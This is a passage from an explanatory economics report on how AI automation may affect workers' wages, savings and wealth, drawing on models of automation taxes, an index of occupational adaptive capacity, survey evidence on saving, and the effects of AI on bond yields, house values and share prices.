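Beraja and Zorzi measure the gain as the permanent rise in spending that would make people equally well off. The overall gain is 0.20 percent. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 percent, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations 0.08 percent. For a family that spends $54,000 a year, the gain in automated occupations is worth about $430 a year and the loss in other occupations about $100. An earlier draft with the same title (Beraja and Zorzi 2022) put the overall gain at about 4 percent, a figure that still appears in summaries but is twenty times the published one.

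In Beraja and Zorzi's model, displaced workers gain more from a tax on automation when households have less liquid wealth. When they assumed that this wealth equals 35 percent of yearly national output instead of 50 percent, the gain to automated workers rose to 0.91 percent. To help these workers as much with direct payments, the government would have to give the average automated worker about $19,000 in present value, or $1.1 trillion in total. That is about 40 times the present value of what the US spends on Trade Adjustment Assistance, its program for workers who lose jobs to imports.

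AI may differ from the machines in this simulation in ways that weaken the case for delay. Beraja and Zorzi note that software for handling language tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily than cashiers or machine operators. In their simulation, automation raises spending by only 5.3 percent over 40 years, so a delay gives up little. If AI turns out to be far more productive, each year of delay will give up more.

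### Other arguments for a tax

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues for a tax on automation because the workers a firm lays off spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. If ten equal firms share a market and automating one task removes $1,000 of spending, the firm that automates loses $100 of sales and its rivals lose $900. A tax of $900 per automated task would make the firm take the whole loss into account, but the government would have to know how many tasks each firm has automated. The argument also assumes that shareholders spend little of what the firm saves on wages, because their spending would replace the lost sales.

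*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) gives a different reason for a tax, finding that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider moving into manual jobs. The effect of a tax also depends on the kind of automation it stops. According to MIT's *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that American firms have often automated the work of people without college degrees who earned more than similar workers elsewhere. Cutting those wages raised profits but did little for productivity. A tax that stopped this kind of automation would therefore cost the economy less than one that stopped automation with large productivity gains.

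Beraja and Zorzi suggest that a government might not need a new tax, since it could temporarily lower existing subsidies for automation, as South Korea did with a tax credit, or require firms that automate to pay severance. They concede that AI software may be harder to identify for tax purposes than a self-driving truck.

### When households own a share of the gains

In Beraja and Zorzi's model, profits reach workers in proportion to what they earn, which keeps ownership out of the story. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, brings it in. Households have either high or low skills, move between the two over time, and save in a single asset that resembles a fund owning all the country's capital. Its return is

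R = r + θ × Π ÷ K

R is the return households earn on their wealth, and r is what ordinary productive capital earns after wear and tear. Π is the profit from automation, which is the wages firms save by giving tasks to machines minus the cost of the machines and any tax on them. K is the country's total capital, which equals the total wealth of its households. θ, which Bayraktar sets at 0.45, is the share of the automation profit that reaches households in the country. The rest goes to foreign owners or elsewhere.

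Dividing by K turns the profit into an amount per dollar of wealth, so each household benefits in proportion to what it owns. In Bayraktar's adverse scenario, the last part of the equation adds half a percentage point to the return. A household with $1 million receives $5,000 from automation, one with $10,000 receives $50, and one with no wealth receives nothing.

Bayraktar runs the model under two sets of assumptions. In the adverse scenario, full automation would raise productivity by about 20 percent, machines take over most low-skilled work, fewer people move up into high-skilled jobs, and AI quickly makes existing equipment obsolete. In the productivity-led scenario, full automation would raise productivity by about 49 percent, machines displace less low-skilled work, and old equipment keeps most of its value. The table compares each scenario with the same economy without automation.

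| Change from no automation | Adverse | Productivity-led |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −22% | +44% |
| Household spending | −51% | +18% |
| Total capital | −20% | +63% |
| Pay of a high-skilled worker | +42% | +89% |
| Pay of a low-skilled worker | −78% | −26% |

Savers do badly in the adverse scenario too. The return on productive capital falls from 13.8 percent to 0.1 percent, mainly because capital wears out or goes out of date at 19 percent a year instead of 6 percent. The extra half point from automation hardly matters beside that. This is shared risk for a whole country. (Bayraktar chose some of the settings to make the model solvable, so these percentages are not forecasts of real returns.)

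Even in the productivity-led scenario, low-skilled households with little wealth spend 17 percent less than they would without automation. Their pay falls, and they own too little capital to make up for it.

Raising θ from 0 to 0.60 in the adverse scenario increases total household spending by only 1.5 percent. The extra profit goes to households in proportion to their existing wealth, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people without wealth received shares.

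How easily people move into better jobs matters much more. At the same level of automation, household spending is 46 percent higher than in the adverse scenario if AI has no effect on moves between low- and high-skilled work, and 91 percent higher if AI helps people move up. Bayraktar notes that no evidence yet shows which scenario is right. The scenarios also describe an economy long after it has adjusted, so they leave out the years of transition that matter most in Beraja and Zorzi's model.

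A tax on automation can help or hurt households, depending on the scenario. A tax high enough to stop firms from using automation would double household spending in the adverse scenario and reduce it by 15 percent in the productivity-led one.

### Where the United States stands

Bayraktar estimates that the US economy of 2026 is near the boundary between the two scenarios, slightly on the adverse side. In this calculation, when owners of capital receive a dollar of AI profit, they spend about 1.6 cents of it, higher pay across the workforce adds 0.5 cents, and workers in exposed jobs lose 2.5 cents of pay, for a net loss of about a third of a cent.

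This reading is very rough. The 1.6 cents comes from data on who owns shares and from Federal Reserve estimates of how much people spend when their wealth rises (0.8 cents per dollar for the highest-earning fifth of households and 7.5 cents for everyone else). But Bayraktar picked the 0.5 and 2.5 cents as plausible inputs because data linking AI use to changes in pay are still too limited to estimate them. Varying both within the range Bayraktar considers reasonable moves the result from a loss of 1.9 cents to a gain of 1.6 cents. How close the result is to the boundary depends on the chosen inputs, so the calculation doesn't reliably show which of the two scenarios applies.

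### How much capital it takes to replace a wage

Owning a share of AI's gains is a weak cushion for most workers because replacing lost pay takes so much wealth. At a 4 percent return, a worker needs $750,000 in investments to replace $30,000 of yearly pay. If AI raises that return by 2 percentage points, a worker with $100,000 in savings earns an extra $2,000 a year, one fifteenth of the lost pay. Replacing all $30,000 from the extra return alone would take $1.5 million in savings.

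Workers can also spend down their savings, and they don't need the money to last forever. The table shows how much savings a person needs in order to draw $30,000 a year, with nothing left at the end except in the last row. It ignores taxes.

| How long the loss lasts | 2% return | 4% return | 6% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $141,000 | $134,000 | $126,000 |
| 10 years | $269,000 | $243,000 | $221,000 |
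| 20 years | $491,000 | $408,000 | $344,000 |
| Forever | $1,500,000 | $750,000 | $500,000 |

For a short loss of income, the amount saved matters far more than the return. Someone with $100,000 earning 4 percent could draw $30,000 a year for a little over three and a half years, and a 6 percent return would add about two months. A higher return makes a big difference only to people who can already live mostly on investment income.

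A 47-year-old who loses $30,000 of pay a year until retiring at 67 would need investments worth almost twice the median American family's net worth to replace it, and much of that net worth is in a home, which pays no cash income. AI could also raise or lower both the value of the investments and their return.

### Narrower wage gaps, wider wealth gaps

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *AI Adoption and Inequality*, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) examine workers who do have investments. They use a British survey of 28,588 employees in 14,780 households between 2016 and 2020 that records jobs, pay and wealth. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income have jobs with high AI exposure, compared with 15 percent at the 10th. Exposure to earlier automation had the opposite pattern. Couples also tend to have similar AI exposure, so a partner's pay may be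 a weaker cushion than it was in the Danish bank records.

In Rockall and colleagues' model, AI lets capital take over a share of the tasks in each occupation. This lowers pay in exposed jobs but makes the whole economy more productive, which raises pay in the others. Firms want more capital, and its return rises because savers supply it only slowly. Only one person in ten can invest in capital. The model treats defined-contribution pension accounts as capital investments that gain from higher returns, and defined-benefit pensions as safe assets that don't.

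Nobody knows how large the AI shock will be, so they assume that by 2048 it will raise capital's share of national income by 5.5 percentage points, as much as it rose between 1980 and 2014. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 100 when one person has everything.

| Change | Past automation | AI | AI, raising the value of some workers' tasks | AI, when firms choose how much to adopt |
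|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

AI narrows wage gaps because it mostly lowers high wages, and it widens wealth gaps because the people with high wages also own most of the capital. The highest earners gain more in investment income than they lose in pay. If AI also makes well-paid workers' remaining tasks more valuable, wage gaps hardly narrow, but the widening of wealth gaps barely changes.

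When firms choose how much AI to use, they adopt much more of it, because replacing a highly paid worker saves more than replacing a low-paid one. Output then grows twice as much, but average pay falls slightly, so nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital.

The assumed shock may be too large. As *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out, Rognlie (2015) showed that much of the measured rise in capital's share of income came from housing and firms' markups, not from productive capital. If this is also true of Britain, Rockall and colleagues have attributed too much of the rise to automation, and their estimates for AI contain the same error. Correcting it would make the effects smaller but wouldn't change their direction.

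Rockall and colleagues also tested a permanent 15 percent tax on capital that funds an equal cash payment to every household. Inequality falls, but the average wage drops by 11.8 percent and output by 26.9 percent, which leaves output about 12 percent lower than before AI arrived. The loss is so large partly because the tax covers all capital, so firms cut back on ordinary machines as well as AI. Beraja and Zorzi's tax is smaller, applies only to new automation and ends after about 25 years. Workers in the British model also don't get stuck between occupations, so slowing AI doesn't bring the benefit it does in Beraja and Zorzi's model.

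### Why the models disagree

| | Beraja and Zorzi | Bayraktar | Rockall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What machines do to workers | Lower pay in automated occupations, raise it in others | Lower low-skilled pay, raise high-skilled pay | Lower pay in exposed jobs, raise it elsewhere |
| Who gets the profits | All workers, in proportion to earnings | Households, in proportion to wealth | The tenth of people who can invest in capital |
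| Changing occupation | Slow and costly | Depends on the scenario | Impossible |
| Period covered | The whole transition | The long run only | The long run only |

AI's effect on wages depends mostly on whether it replaces workers or makes them more productive. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital. If the ease of substituting AI for labor is below a certain threshold, better AI raises both wages and the return on savings, and most workers need less of a cushion. Above the threshold, wages fall. Yango places the threshold well above standard estimates of how easily machines replace labor, but most of the evidence comes from older technology, and AI might be easier to substitute for people.

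In the extreme case, AI could do every task the economy needs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) shows that almost all income would then go to capital, and how rich people are would depend only on what they own. Wages would survive only if some essential tasks still required a human. The prospect of full automation is the strongest reason to give everyone a claim on capital, for example through a public wealth fund, but it is far from the job market that laid-off workers face today.

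All three models fix ownership in advance, so they don't show who will own the gains. Bayraktar's and Rockall's results for poorer households depend heavily on that assumption.

The case for slowing AI may depend most on how quickly a model assumes people can change occupation. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, anyone who waits long enough gets a chance to move. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) instead limits the number of places in retraining programs, so displaced workers have to queue, and those who would have retrained may leave the labor force if the wait is long. At the peak of the displacement, each additional displaced worker costs the others in the queue a total of 1.29 years of average earnings.

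Under these assumptions, fast adoption must raise labor productivity by a further 7.2 percent to leave people as well off as they would be with slower adoption, and by 12.0 percent to produce as much market output. Goldman Sachs, whose estimate Bayraktar cites, expects full adoption of generative AI to raise labor productivity in rich countries by about 15 percent. If that is right, fast adoption is better for the economy as a whole, though not for the workers who leave the labor force. With a gain half that size, people would be barely better off than with slower adoption. Where retraining places are very scarce, many displaced workers leave the labor force even under slow adoption, so slowing adoption does less to keep them in work.

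## How much wealth workers in AI-exposed jobs hold

Economic models have to assume how many workers AI will displace. So far the number looks small, but young people seem to be finding it harder to get office jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and grew about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more people leaving. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment has kept growing. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative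 Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) looked at workers of all ages and found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations. However, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, by Dallas Fed economists Dodini and Smith, found that by early 2025 postings in Texas had fallen about 8 percent for each extra 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI can automate.

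Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap among young workers. The gap shrinks when they account for each occupation's education requirements, and it is larger in the payroll records than in national surveys. But AI probably explains at least part of it, because the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked and appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them.

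A graduate who can't find a job gets no severance pay and usually no unemployment benefits, so she relies mostly on her parents. Among older workers, Diamant (2026), in *AI may be nudging some older workers into early retirement, study finds*, reports early evidence from Boston College suggesting that those over 55 in AI-exposed jobs now leave them more often than before ChatGPT.

### An index of workers' capacity to adapt

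If AI starts to displace experienced workers, their savings will matter much more. Manning and Aguirre compared 356 occupations, which employ 95.9 percent of American workers, by AI exposure and by how well workers could cope with losing their jobs. They took their exposure measure from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who estimated the share of an occupation's tasks that people could do in half the time with a language model, giving half weight to tasks that would also need extra software.

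Their adaptive capacity index has four parts:

- Net liquid wealth is the median for workers in the occupation.
- Skill transferability is how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are large or likely to grow.
- Job density is the number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work.
- Age is the share of workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score.

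Manning and Aguirre measure each part as the number of standard deviations an occupation is from the average. They average the four parts with equal weights and rank the occupations from 0 to 100. An occupation that scores 75 has more capacity to adapt than the occupations of 75 percent of workers.

More exposed occupations tend to score higher for capacity, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity, compared with about 18.6 million if exposure and capacity were unrelated. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of all the workers covered, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. This vulnerable group is still about two thirds as large as the 9.3 million expected by chance.

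| Occupation | AI exposure | Capacity score | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53% | 24 | 469,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
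| Computer systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

The 6.1 million vulnerable workers are in ten occupations, and more than 80 percent of them are office clerks, secretaries or medical secretaries. About 86 percent are women, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the Brookings Institution. Women's employment in exposed jobs is already growing more slowly than men's. In *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, written for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) traces most of that difference to workers without a bachelor's degree.

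The count of vulnerable workers depends heavily on the cutoff. The group includes 3.8 million office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance agents who score between 22 and 24, just under the cutoff of 25, and a small change in method could move most of them out. The book-chapter version of the Manning and Aguirre study covers 300 occupations and counts only 3.3 million vulnerable workers. The link between exposure and capacity is less sensitive to method. A replication, *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026), found a correlation of 0.47 after replacing the commercial data on job density with public data.

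Vulnerable workers are also spread fairly evenly around the country. Their share of local jobs is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, but it is between 3.1 and 5.2 percent in nine in ten metropolitan areas. Losing clerical jobs alone would therefore be less likely to drive down a town's house prices than losing its main factory. Layoffs of professionals could do more damage in places like San Jose, where few workers count as vulnerable but many have exposed jobs.

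### What the index counts as wealth

Manning and Aguirre start with a person's total wealth and subtract unsecured debts and the equity in homes, businesses and vehicles. The data come from a Census Bureau survey for 2022 to 2024. They use the logarithm of each occupation's median, so a rise from $1,000 to $10,000 counts as much as one from $10,000 to $100,000. The logarithm suits a measure of financial cushion because extra money helps most when a family has little.

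The definition doesn't subtract retirement accounts, so a 401(k) balance appears to count as liquid wealth even though cashing it out early is expensive. This probably makes professionals look better protected than they are. The definition also leaves out defined-benefit pensions, because the survey does not put a value on them. Some of the vulnerable workers, such as court and municipal clerks, tax examiners and the people who check eligibility for public benefits, mostly work for governments, which usually still offer such pensions. An older clerk close to the payout age may therefore have a better cushion than her score suggests.

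Whether the index should leave out home equity is less clear. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, notes that many households save mainly through their homes and suggests also calculating the index with home equity included. People seldom draw on home equity after losing a job, which supports Manning and Aguirre's choice. But a 58-year-old secretary who has paid off her mortgage needs much less each month than one who rents, and the index scores them the same if their bank balances are the same.

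Wealth alone has a correlation of 0.59 with AI exposure, stronger than the whole index. The correlation is 0.43 for job density, 0.23 for skill transferability and 0.15 for the share of older workers, which counts against an occupation. Manning and Aguirre also report how the four parts relate to one another, which makes it possible to work out what wealth adds to the result:

all four parts: (0.59 + 0.43 + 0.23 − 0.15) ÷ 2.19 ≈ 0.50

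without wealth: (0.43 + 0.23 − 0.15) ÷ 1.69 ≈ 0.30

Each sum is divided by the standard deviation of the parts added together. If the index left out wealth, exposed workers would still look somewhat better placed than others, but the link with exposure would be much weaker. The reassuring result therefore depends a good deal on how well the index measures what people could actually spend.

British data show a similar pattern, using a broader measure of wealth that includes homes and pensions. In the survey that Rockall and colleagues used, high earners, who are most likely to have exposed jobs, also held the most wealth, kept more of it in shares and similar assets, and relied least on wages. Rockall and colleagues link exposure to wealth only through income, so they don't show what people in a particular exposed occupation own. They also leave out the self-employed, such as freelance translators,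 whose occupation has an exposure of 82 percent in Manning and Aguirre's data.

### What occupation medians hide

The index only ranks occupations against one another, so a high score doesn't guarantee a large cushion. Most Americans have little liquid wealth, so an occupation could rank above the median even if its workers' savings would last only a few months.

Workers in the same occupation can also have very different savings, as Manning and colleagues note of software developers. Those with the least are likely to be young and still paying off student loans, and young workers are the ones firms have been hiring less. Some occupations' median wealth figures are also imprecise, because Manning and Aguirre include occupations with as few as 15 survey respondents, where the median is simply the wealth of the eighth-richest person.

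The San Francisco Fed's *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* (2025) estimates that more than 6 million highly exposed workers, or 20 percent of the total, live in lower-income households. This group differs from Manning and Aguirre's 6.1 million because it is defined by household income. It can include a badly paid junior web developer, whose occupation scores 97 on the index, and leave out a secretary whose husband earns a lot.

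The index treats a young workforce as an advantage because younger people find it easier to change occupation. Papanikolaou objects that most of a young person's wealth is their future pay. Suppose a 25-year-old with $10,000 in savings and a 60-year-old with $400,000 both earn $60,000, and AI lowers their pay by 10 percent until they retire at 65. Ignoring interest, the younger worker loses $240,000, or 24 times her savings, while the older worker loses $30,000, less than a tenth of his.

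However, past technology has hurt older and better-paid workers. Papanikolaou describes research by Kogan and colleagues (2023) on American workers' earnings between 1980 and 2010. When a new technology raised demand for an occupation, newcomers earned more, but people already in it lost a little on average. Losses were largest for older workers and those who earned more than colleagues in the same occupation and industry, probably because their skills were hard to use elsewhere. If AI has this effect, the people who lose most will often have above-average savings for their occupation, but they'll also have higher pay to replace.

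### Savings against spending

Professionals have more savings, but they also have larger mortgages and other bills. US states cap unemployment benefits, so benefits replace a smaller share of a high wage. The figures below are for two hypothetical workers, each the only earner in the family.

| | Office clerk | Financial analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly take-home pay | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Monthly spending | $2,900 | $7,000 |
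| Monthly unemployment benefits | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| Liquid savings | $7,000 | $70,000 |
| Months covered while out of work, with benefits | 5 | 14 |
| Months covered if pay falls 30 percent for good | 9 | 50 |

The analyst has ten times the clerk's savings but can stay out of work less than three times as long. If she searches for six months and then takes a job at 70 percent of her old pay, the search uses up $30,000 and the remaining $40,000 covers her shortfall for another 29 months. If she is 45 when she loses her job, she still has about 17 years of work left at the lower pay when her savings run out.

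The analyst can still adjust more easily than the clerk. Suppose the analyst has fixed costs of $5,000 a month, such as a mortgage and childcare, and the clerk has $2,200. To live on 70 percent of her old pay, the analyst must cut $1,400 from the $2,000 she has left after fixed costs, which would be painful but possible. The clerk would have to cut $800 but has only $700 left, so she would need to move somewhere cheaper, find more income or go into debt. The analyst is probably better placed, as the index indicates, but neither worker has nearly enough savings to replace the income from a lost career.

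### When similar jobs shrink together

Like the bank records, the index is based mostly on evidence from local layoffs. Manning and colleagues note that if AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of available jobs may matter more than workers' savings or skills.

The skill measure is particularly weak in this case because it weights each possible new occupation by its size and projected growth to 2034, but not by its AI exposure. An analyst scores well partly because her skills suit many other office jobs, but AI may reduce the number of those jobs too. Her savings would then have to last through a longer job search.

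High exposure may not lead to job loss. Papanikolaou explains that the outcome depends on how AI's effects are spread across an occupation's tasks. Automatic switching replaced nearly everything telephone operators did, so their jobs disappeared. A tool that files an economist's expense reports frees up time for other work and may raise demand for economists. Hampole and colleagues (2025), whose work he summarizes, found this pattern in data on AI use by firms. Highly paid occupations saw modest gains in demand relative to others despite their high exposure. If that continues, many of the wealthiest exposed workers will never need to draw on their wealth. Office clerks, who have less to fall back on, may be more like the telephone operators because AI can help with most kinds of paperwork.

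### Workers who fear AI expect to save less

In economic theory, people who think they may lose their jobs save more beforehand. Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026), in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations about Saving*, tested this for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston with a national survey of about 1,300 household heads, run in December 2024 and again in December 2025. They used only employed people's answers. The share who feared losing their own job to AI rose from 5 percent to just over 10 percent, according to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey*. The share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11 to 21 percent.

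Chapleau and colleagues found that workers who feared AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save less, after controlling for income, age, occupation and recent saving. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The effect was strongest among men and people over 45, though some of these groups were small. About a tenth of respondents were worried about AI, so the 2025 survey included at most about 130 such people.

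The most likely explanation is that many worried workers had no money to spare. Among all workers who said they could afford less in 2025 than a year earlier, 35 percent expected to save less, compared with 11 percent of those who could afford the same. Workers who were both worried about AI and able to afford less were the most likely to expect a lower saving rate. Some may also have expected to lose work soon. The survey measures planned saving, not actual saving. Chapleau and colleagues define saving as income that people neither spend nor invest, so someone who plans to put more into shares and less into the bank could count as saving less.

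Workers may fear AI more than their current risk justifies. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, workers estimated on average a 20 percent chance of losing their job to AI within two years, and those who used AI at work estimated 25 percent. Each extra ten hours of weekly AI use was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even among people in similar occupations. In a separate 2024 survey, American workers estimated a 13 percent chance of losing their job for any reason within a year, or about 24 percent over two years. For both surveys' estimates to be accurate, AI would have to account for most of the risk of job loss, which the layoff data don't support so far.

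Even if the fears are premature, a fall in saving would leave people less prepared if AI displaces them later. They would also have less room to cushion a layoff by cutting back on saving, as Danish households did. A family that has already stopped saving would have to draw down its accounts or cut its spending from the first month.

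## How AI could change the value of shares, homes and pensions

A worker who stops adding to her savings depends more on the future value of what she has already saved. In the evidence so far, asset prices mostly moved with conditions in one town or at one employer. AI could cause a repricing across the whole country, meaning a lasting change in asset values because investors expect different income from the assets or because interest rates have changed.

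### Why faster growth can leave a house price where it was

Anyone who buys a house, a share or a bond pays today for income that arrives later. If that income grows at a steady rate forever, a simple formula gives the price:

value = yearly income ÷ (interest rate − growth)

The interest rate here is the yearly return that buyers demand, including extra return for risk. Growth is how fast the income from the asset rises. For a family living in its own house, the income is the rent it doesn't have to pay. The table applies the formula to a house that would rent for $20,000 a year.

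| What happens | Interest rate | Rent growth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 1% | $500,000 |
| Interest rates rise | 6% | 1% | $400,000 |
| Interest rates and rent growth both rise a point | 6% | 2% | $500,000 |
| Rent growth rises a point, interest rates two | 7% | 2% | $400,000 |
| Only rent growth rises | 5% | 2% | $667,000 |

Faster economic growth usually means faster growth in rents, but it may also mean higher interest rates, and only the gap between rent growth and interest rates affects home prices. Payments on ordinary bonds don't grow, so higher rates reduce what the bonds are worth. A bond that promises $1,000 in ten years is worth $676 at an interest rate of 4 percent and $614 at 5 percent.

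The formula also explains why the prices of fast-growing companies swing so much. If investors demand 8 percent and expect 6 percent growth, the gap is 2 points and the shares cost 50 times the yearly income they bring. If expected growth then slips to 5 percent, the gap becomes 3 points and the shares lose a third of their value, even if the company's income this year is the same. The same one-point change lowers the price of the house in the table by only a fifth, because its gap was already 4 points.

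The formula assumes that income grows at a constant rate forever, which no income does, and it gives absurd prices when growth is close to the interest rate. It is therefore only a guide to the direction and rough size of price changes.

### Why AI could push interest rates either way

Economists disagree about what AI would do to interest rates. The usual view starts from how people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. In the standard model:

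safe interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of an extreme outcome + (risk aversion × expected growth) − caution

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later. An extreme outcome is either human extinction or an abundance so complete that money stops mattering, and either would make saving pointless. Risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and 2 is a common value. Caution is the extra saving people do because they are unsure about their future income.

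*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this logic to argue that interest rates reflect what investors expect from AI. Long-term rates should rise once investors take seriously the possibility that AI will speed up growth or cause extinction. With risk aversion of 2, one extra percentage point of growth raises the safe rate by two points. The fourth row of the table shows this case, in which faster growth lowers the price of the house by $100,000.

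Interest rates can fall if the gains from AI go to a few people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which AI can do most human work and economic growth jumps from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to almost zero because households who expect to lose out want safe assets. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. In such an economy, a family's government bonds could gain value while risky assets sold at a much larger discount.

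### Bond yields around new AI models

Government bond prices offer a partial test, because the payments on these bonds don't depend directly on AI companies' profits. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked the yields on US government bonds (the interest rates implied by their prices) before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

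Many other things moved bond prices in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the pattern could be luck. They measured yields around 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and after allowing for the many bonds they tested, the result had about a 4 percent probability of arising by chance. For a window of 30 days the figure was 13 percent, which is too high to rule out luck. A second test, which shifts the yield data in time instead of the dates, gave 8 percent for the shorter window and 15 percent for the longer one.

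Yields fell mainly around releases that seemed to be good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. In 17 cases, forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around the release, and yields fell clearly. In the other 13, they moved it further away, and yields changed little. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), extended the test to models that anyone can download and run, and found that yields rose around those releases.

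Investors do seem to react to AI, but the direction of their reaction is puzzling. In the standard model, the average fall in yields means that investors lowered their forecast of yearly growth in spending by 0.049 percentage points, or that they lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. It would be odd if good news about AI made investors more pessimistic about growth.

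Andrews and Farboodi also suggest that AI profits may go to rich households that save most of what they earn and put some of it into safe bonds, or that the government's finances may improve. Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author argue for the second explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post on the blog thetwocents. They start from Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly over a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion on programs such as Social Security. Faster growth has the reverse effect and makes government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in.

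In the data they use, the ten-year yield fell 0.09 percentage points over 15 days, which they calculate is consistent with roughly 0.01 percentage points of extra growth a year. A small fall in yields implies slower growth under the standard model but faster growth under theirs, and the bond data can't settle which is right. Their explanation would also fail if Congress used the extra revenue to cut taxes, as it did in the early 2000s.

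For households, the changes so far are small. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in yields raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1 percent and a 30-year bond by about 3 percent, if each makes a single payment at the end. If buyers of the $500,000 house also accepted an annual return 0.1 points lower, its price would rise by about $13,000.

### The boom in shares and the autumn sell-off

AI has moved share prices much more. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, notes that the price of the S&P 500 is historically high relative to its dividends, and that the technology-heavy Nasdaq has pulled further ahead of the wider market since 2023. In the formula, this means investors have accepted a very small gap between the return they demand and the growth they expect, so small changes in either move prices a lot.

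Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, to measure weekly growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026. They then sorted companies into five groups by how closely their share prices followed that growth. Shares in the group that followed it most closely went on to beat those in the group that followed it least by 0.6 percent a week. If that lasted a year, the lead would be about 37 percent.

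Borri and colleagues found that a rally in technology companies did not fully explain the lead. After they allowed for the returns on computer chip makers, it was still 0.35 percent a week, and it was 0.34 percent when they left out the weeks in which leading AI companies released new models. In other developed countries it was only 0.1 percent. But OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use, many of its customers are software developers, and the records stop before the autumn. If the lead came from investors steadily raising their hopes for AI, there is no reason to expect it to continue once they stop.

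Some of the early stock market gains from AI went to firms that could use it to save labor. Borri and colleagues report that Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) found that after ChatGPT came out, shares in firms whose workers did many tasks that AI could do rose about 5 percent relative to shares in firms whose workers did few. Those gains help the firms' shareholders, but the labor savings may hurt the workers who do those tasks.

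The boom partly reversed in the autumn of 2026. Carbonaro's figures show that the S&P 500 fell nearly 12 percent and Nvidia fell 47.5 percent between October 6 and November 20. Both falls are consistent with the formula even if current profits did not change. A market loses 12 percent if its gap widens from 3 points to 3.4, and a company loses 47 percent if its gap widens from 2 points to 3.8. Nvidia would then have to gain about 90 percent to return to its October price.

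Most families are exposed to these swings through their retirement accounts. The ten largest mutual funds in 401(k) plans held an average of 38 percent of their money in technology and communication companies in the spring of 2026, according to Morningstar data in Fortune (2026). If those shares fell 25 percent and the funds' other holdings fell 4 percent, a fund with 38 percent in those companies would lose about 12 percent, while a fund with 10 percent in them would lose about 6 percent.

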